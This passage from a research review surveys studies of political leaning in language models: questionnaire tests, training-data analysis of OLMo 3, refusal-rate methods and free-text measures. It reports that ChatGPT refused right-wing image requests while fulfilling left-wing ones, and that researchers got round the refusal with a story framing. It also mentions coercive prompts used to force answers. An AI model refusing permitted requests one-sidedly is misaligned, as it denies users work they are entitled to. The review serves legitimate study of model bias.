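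Feng's experiment has a similar limitation, because it used deliberately partisan text to show what further training on documents can do. Together, the two experiments show that either kind of text can shift a model's political leaning. Santurkar's study compares models that companies sold, but it cannot separate the effects of the training stages. The three studies therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions seem to. Rozado describes a way to reconcile them. A model might absorb a leaning in pretraining that shows only once fine-tuning has taught it to answer questions, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. He also considers whether other developers copied ChatGPT's leaning by training on its output, but doubts that this could explain all 24 models.

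In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic exercises, and tested them during training. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views. Training on WildChat raised a small Llama 3 model's average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. That increase may not be a political shift, because most of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive whatever the topic.

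Bhatia and colleagues then added preference training, a form of human-feedback training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They conclude that it changed the models' stances little, because the two answers in standard datasets usually take the same position. But with one method, support for action on climate change rose by as much as 0.27. When they trained models on pairs they had made with opposing positions, one method raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.53.

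Fine-tuning can also make a model less partisan. In Tam (2026), *The Neutral Mask*, the base version of Llama 3.1 completed a sentence about abortion access with a progressive argument and one about public health insurance with a conservative attack. The conversational version gave balanced or descriptive answers to both. The base model was partisan but did not lean consistently to one side, so an average score near zero would hide its partisanship.

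### A model followed from pretraining onwards

The most direct evidence on both pre-training and post-training comes from OLMo 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the documents used at each stage and had other models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also tested the version of OLMo 3 produced by each stage on 239 statements from European voting advice quizzes, collecting 2,160 answers per statement across different wordings. They then compared the positions in the data with the model's on eight policy issues.

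| Stage of training | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation between data and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, main part | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Pretraining, final part | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The base model's answers already leaned the same way as the later versions' answers. They supported an expanded welfare state and environmental protection, for example, and opposed restrictive migration policy, but showed no statistically significant position on two of the eight issues. The later training data contained a smaller share of political documents, but those documents were much more one-sided. Positions in the fine-tuning data were significantly stronger than those in the pretraining text on five of the eight issues.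 Most likely, this model's leaning began in pretraining, and later training reinforced it or made it easier to measure. This fits the slight leftward leaning that Rozado found in base models' free text.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only eight issues, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.91 correlation is 0.59 to 0.98. The data from every stage also lean the same way on each issue, so a high correlation at one stage does not show that the data from that stage caused the model's leaning. Ceron and colleagues found that even the pretraining datasets of different models correlate at 0.96 on average, so OLMo 3 would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own.

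*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), an earlier study of OLMo models, found no significant correlation between the models' views on US Supreme Court cases and their fine-tuning or preference data. But it found relevant fine-tuning documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and relevant preference data for only 10, so it could easily have missed a relationship.

Ceron and colleagues do not claim that changing the data would change the model to the same degree. OLMo 3 was also the only model for which they had the data from every training stage. None of these studies ran the stronger test of pretraining two models from scratch on text with different political mixes, then giving both the same fine-tuning.

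## Whether the tests measure a stable leaning

A chatbot's answers on a questionnaire may not predict what it writes when someone asks it to explain a policy or draft a speech, and people rarely ask it to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". This objection applies to all five studies. It applies least to Feng and colleagues, who let the GPT models write free-form replies but still prompted them with questionnaire statements.

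### What models do when nobody forces a choice

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested the objection. They first reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass test. Ten had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers, and only three had checked whether changing the prompt altered the result.

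The team then gave the 62 statements to ten conversational models: three sizes of Llama 2, three models from the Mistral family, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first prompt listed the four answers but did not tell the model to choose one. Neither version of GPT-4 gave a valid answer to any statement, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 gave only one in total. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to only 75.8% of the statements.

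In a sample of 100 invalid replies, only 6% declined to engage. Although 95% stressed that the model could not hold an opinion, 63% argued both sides and 22% argued one side. The Political Compass has no option for a balanced answer, and it does not record when a model disclaims any opinion and then argues for one.

Röttger and colleagues next added increasingly forceful instructions. The last one included a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model chose an answer. GPT-3.5 now gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the statements, while GPT-4 still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompt contained threats.

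To test the effect of wording, the team asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for their views in ten nearly identical ways. Both models scored in the left-libertarian quadrant every time, but their positions within it varied by about three points on scales from −10 to +10.

| Model | Wording of the question | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | asks for its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
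| Mistral 7B | asks how it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | asks how it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | tells it to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Across the ten wordings, Mistral's economic score varied by 2.4 points, more than the standard deviation of 1.74 across the 24 models in Rozado's study, so a ranking of models based on a single wording would mean little. The same word could also affect the two models differently. The word "perceives" produced Mistral's most left-wing economic score and GPT-3.5's most centrist one. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral to 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view".

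In the last experiment, the two models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements were from left to right, and most changes on social statements were towards the libertarian side.

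That rightward shift is hard to interpret. No statement changed from disagreement to agreement, so the models may just disagree more often when they write essays. The direction of the shift would then depend on how the test's statements are worded. The free-text prompts also told the model to take a clear stance, which ordinary users seldom do. Röttger and colleagues do not claim to have found the models' real politics, and they advise researchers to limit their claims to the setting they tested.

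Narayanan and Kapoor had raised similar doubts in AI Snake Oil in August 2023, soon after Motoki and colleagues published their study of partisan personas. The pair put the 62 statements to ChatGPT, which that study had not tested. The GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 52 of them (84%) and answered five directly. The GPT-3.5 version declined on 33 (53%) and answered 24 directly. When they told it to pick an option, both versions answered directly about 80% of the time.

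The model Motoki tested, by contrast, never declined to answer. The prompt required a list in a fixed format, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that OpenAI had trained its models to comply with such requests because they usually come from other software. The prompt also contained dozens of statements at once, so earlier answers could influence later ones. Colin Fraser, who had also found the effect of party order, saw signs that the model eventually gave the same answer to every statement. Rozado's study of 24 models avoids this problem because it used a new chat for each question.

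### Rozado's reply

Rozado responded to Röttger and colleagues in his *PLOS ONE* article. Across the ten runs of each test, the median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 8.03%. He argued that if the models had no stable leaning, their results would not keep pointing in a similar direction across runs, models and tests. The wording experiment supports him on this point, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter.

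The 8.03% is a weaker measure of wording's effect than it seems, because Rozado's script varied its phrases from question to question, so their effects largely cancel out within a run. Röttger and colleagues used one wording for all 62 statements, so its effect accumulated. A model's average over many wordings can therefore be stable even when its score changes from one wording to another. Rozado's average is the better estimate of how a model typically answers a questionnaire, but a user sees the model's response to only one wording at a time.

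The coefficient also depends on where a scale starts. On the Nolan Test, the models averaged 57.35 for personal freedom, and 8% of that is 4.6 points. That is small relative to 57.35, but it is more than half of the 7.35 points between the average and the test's midpoint of 50.

Rozado accepts the other half of the criticism, calling the concern about forced answers "more valid" and recommending the study of what models write at length. Consistent results across his 11 tests cannot settle that concern, because all the tests are multiple-choice and the format could distort them all in the same way. When he repeated the experiment without the closing phrase that nudged the model to choose, the conversational models' scores hardly changed, but the questions still came with a list of allowed answers. Santurkar and colleagues express the same reservation about their polls, writing that it was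 an open question whether a liberal leaning in multiple-choice answers carries over to conversation.

Later researchers have used Rozado's reply to justify still using the Political Compass. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the agreement between his tests as a reason for choosing it. But it presents its results as positions on that test, not as evidence of unconstrained political reasoning, which is the kind of limited claim Röttger and colleagues recommended.

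### Why reported refusal rates differ so much

The share of questions that models decline varies enormously between studies, even for models sold under the same name.

| Study | Model | Method | No direct or valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Snake Oil | GPT-4 | asked for an opinion | 92% |
| AI Snake Oil | GPT-4 | told to pick an option | about 20% |
| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-4 | options listed, with or without force | nearly 100% |
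| Rozado | GPT-4 | options and a closing phrase | 33% |
| Rozado | average of 24 models | options and a closing phrase | 11% |
| Santurkar and colleagues | some feedback-trained models | probabilities of the answer letters | 1–2% |

Some of this variation reflects real differences between the models. OpenAI updated GPT-4 several times and said in early 2023 that it trained ChatGPT not to take sides on controversial questions. The models Santurkar tested were older and were not chatbots. In Rozado's sample, Google's Gemini declined to answer less than 1% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Instant declined 31% of the time.

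Much of the remaining difference in refusal rates comes from the method. Santurkar and colleagues read only the probabilities of the answer letters, including one for refusing to answer. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of starting its reply with "As an AI", a 9.8% chance of giving one of the opinion letters and a 0.2% chance of giving the refusal letter. In its written replies, it would decline nine times out of ten. The probability method discards the 90% and divides 0.2 by the remaining 10, which gives a refusal rate of 2%.

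Rozado's figures overstate refusals because he counted every one of his script's retries. A few questions that a model always declined could therefore raise its refusal rate considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Feng and colleagues filtered out replies whose stance their detector could not identify with confidence, and these could have included ChatGPT's refusals.

### Rozado's measurements of free text

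Rozado followed his own advice in two further studies. For *The Politics of AI* (Rozado, 2024), he asked 24 models for 30 policy recommendations on each of 20 topics, first for the European Union and then for the United Kingdom. The Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank that *How does your AI assistant vote?* (Silvera, 2024) describes as right-leaning, published the work. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini labelled more than 80% of the proposals left-leaning for both the EU and the UK. Rozado found that most models emphasised social housing and rent control in their housing proposals, and that "nuclear energy" was not among their most frequent terms on energy.

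The 80% figure lacks a human benchmark. A commenter on Rozado's article objected that people on the left write more policy recommendations than free-market libertarians do, so asking for them makes left-wing text more likely. It would help to know how gpt-4o-mini labels proposals from real governments and parties.

The rest of the European study is less open to that objection because Rozado asked the models for information about people, parties and ideologies. The sentiment gap between left and right was large for parties but much smaller for national leaders, who averaged +0.48 on the left and +0.36 on the right, with no consistent pattern across countries. The gap was widest between the extremes, with average sentiment of −0.77 for the far right and +0.06 for the far left, although Rozado changed only the word "right" to "left" in the prompts.

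In January 2025 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published Rozado's second study, which combined four measurements of 20 conversational models.

| Measurement | Material | Result for conversational models |
|---|---|---|
| Language of Congress | 2,000 two-word phrases, half typical of each party | all closer to Democrats |
| Policy recommendations | 30 texts per model on each of 27 US topics | mostly left-leaning for every model |
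| Sentiment | 15 texts per model on each of 290 public figures | more positive about figures on the left |
| Orientation tests | three tests, ten runs each | left of centre on average on both axes |

The first method was new to this field. Rozado searched the Congressional Record from 2010 to 2022 for phrases that one party used far more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. He then compared how often each phrase occurred in the models' texts and in each party's speeches, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical:

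score = D(model, Democrats) − D(model, Republicans)

A negative score means the model's language is closer to the Democrats'. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated at 0.80 with the company AllSides's political bias ratings of those outlets.

This check confirms that the method ranks texts roughly correctly from left to right, but not that a score of zero is neutral. RightWingGPT, which Rozado trained on conservative text, came out only slightly closer to the Republicans. He suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English. If so, neutral writing would also score as Democratic. The sentiment measurement does not depend on vocabulary in this way, so its agreement with the first method is more valuable.

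Rozado put the four results on a common scale and averaged them to rank the models from least to most biased.

| Rank | Model | Rank | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemma 1.1 2B (Google) | 11 | Llama 2 70B (Meta) |
| 2 | Grok Beta (xAI) | 12 | Llama 3 8B (Meta) |
| 3 | Mistral 7B v0.2 (Mistral) | 13 | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) |
| 4 | Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 14 | Llama 3 70B (Meta) |
| 5 | Zephyr 7B (Hugging Face) | 15 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) |
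| 6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 16 | Gemma 1.1 7B (Google) |
| 7 | Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | 17 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
| 8 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 18 | Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral (Nous) |
| 9 | Llama 2 13B (Meta) | 19 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) |
| 10 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 20 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) |

Rozado reports that even the models ranked least biased leaned moderately left, and that a different mix of methods might produce a different order. Google's models took both first and last place, so the developer's identity explains little of the ranking. Size may matter more, since the smaller models within the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families always ranked as less biased. They may actually be less biased, or they may write less coherently and so give the annotator less to detect.

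### A leaning that varies with the subject

Motoki and colleagues also tested free text in their 2025 study, with more mixed results. They took 19 themes from the Pew Political Typology Quiz and had GPT-4 write 20 paragraphs on each from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, scored how similar the general paragraphs were to the partisan ones. The general paragraphs were closer to the left-wing version on 13 themes and to the right-wing version on four, with two ties. They leaned furthest left on the size of government and on offensive speech, and furthest right on American military supremacy. On four of the 19 themes, the left and right similarity scores did not differ significantly.

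The average over all the themes is still left-leaning, as in Rozado's work, but it would poorly reflect what GPT-4 wrote about defence. The study also has the same weakness as the team's earlier one, because GPT-4 itself supplied the left-wing and right-wing texts.

The team avoided that weakness in another part of the study by using real survey answers. GPT-4 answered the Pew quiz 200 times as an "average American", and the team regressed its answers on those of real left-wing Americans. The slope was 0.752, compared with 0.447 for the real average American. With only 19 questions and standard errors of 0.164 and 0.070, the gap could be due to chance. Motoki and colleagues responded to Röttger's criticism by showing that GPT-4's average answers stabilized after about 100 rounds, but repeating one prompt doesn't test the effect of different wording.

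Their image experiment found a kind of leaning that questionnaires easily miss. In early 2024 ChatGPT declined to draw right-wing views of racial equality, racial disparities or acceptance of transgender people, saying that such pictures could spread stereotypes, misinformation or bias. It declined no left-wing request. When the researchers obtained the pictures by putting the request in a story, they saw nothing apparently offensive in them. A test cannot detect this difference in refusals if it repeats a question until the model answers or leaves refusals out of the score.

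### Later versions and newer models

In September 2025, *POW* (2025), a paper on the range of political views that models will express, still summarised the literature as finding that most models are economically left-leaning and fairly liberal by default. Evidence on whether this leaning is shrinking is less consistent.

*"Turning right"?* (Liu, Panwang and Gu, 2025) compared successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Political Compass. The researchers collected 3,000 responses per model from three accounts and kept earlier answers from influencing later ones, as Hedrih (2025) explains in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*. Every version stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, but the newer ones had moved to the right. Because all the versions took the same test, the comparison does not depend on where the test's author put the centre. It still depends on the prompt, since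 an update that changed how a model responds to one wording could move its score without changing what it writes elsewhere.

The direction matches the move towards the centre that Fujimoto and Takemoto found in early 2023. Rozado's combined ranking shows the opposite trend, with GPT-3.5 Turbo tenth, GPT-4 Turbo 15th and GPT-4o 17th. The two results are compatible if updates moved each model to the right but its successor started further to the left. They do rule out a steady move towards neutrality across OpenAI's models. All of these models are now several generations old.

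Tests of newer open models suggest that the leaning grows with size. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* covers seven models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, in 14 languages. For robustness, the study used 11 paraphrases of every Political Compass statement. Larger models consistently shifted towards the libertarian left, which fits the order within model families in Rozado's ranking. This suggests that incoherent writing by small models doesn't fully explain that order, because the test only required models to choose an answer.

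Rozado found models from different companies much alike. But researchers at Ghent University found that models tend to reflect their creators' ideologies and that the language of the prompt also matters, according to PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. Rozado's 2025 study took a mostly American standpoint, and he warned that its results might not apply elsewhere. Models that look alike on American party politics could still differ on questions over which countries disagree.

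Voting advice quizzes also remain in use. *Researchers* (2026), an April announcement from the University of Copenhagen, describes a test of chatbots on statements from the Danish candidate quizzes of 2022 and 2026. The team placed the answers on an economic axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis, and concluded that chatbots are biased and that voters should not rely on them for political advice.
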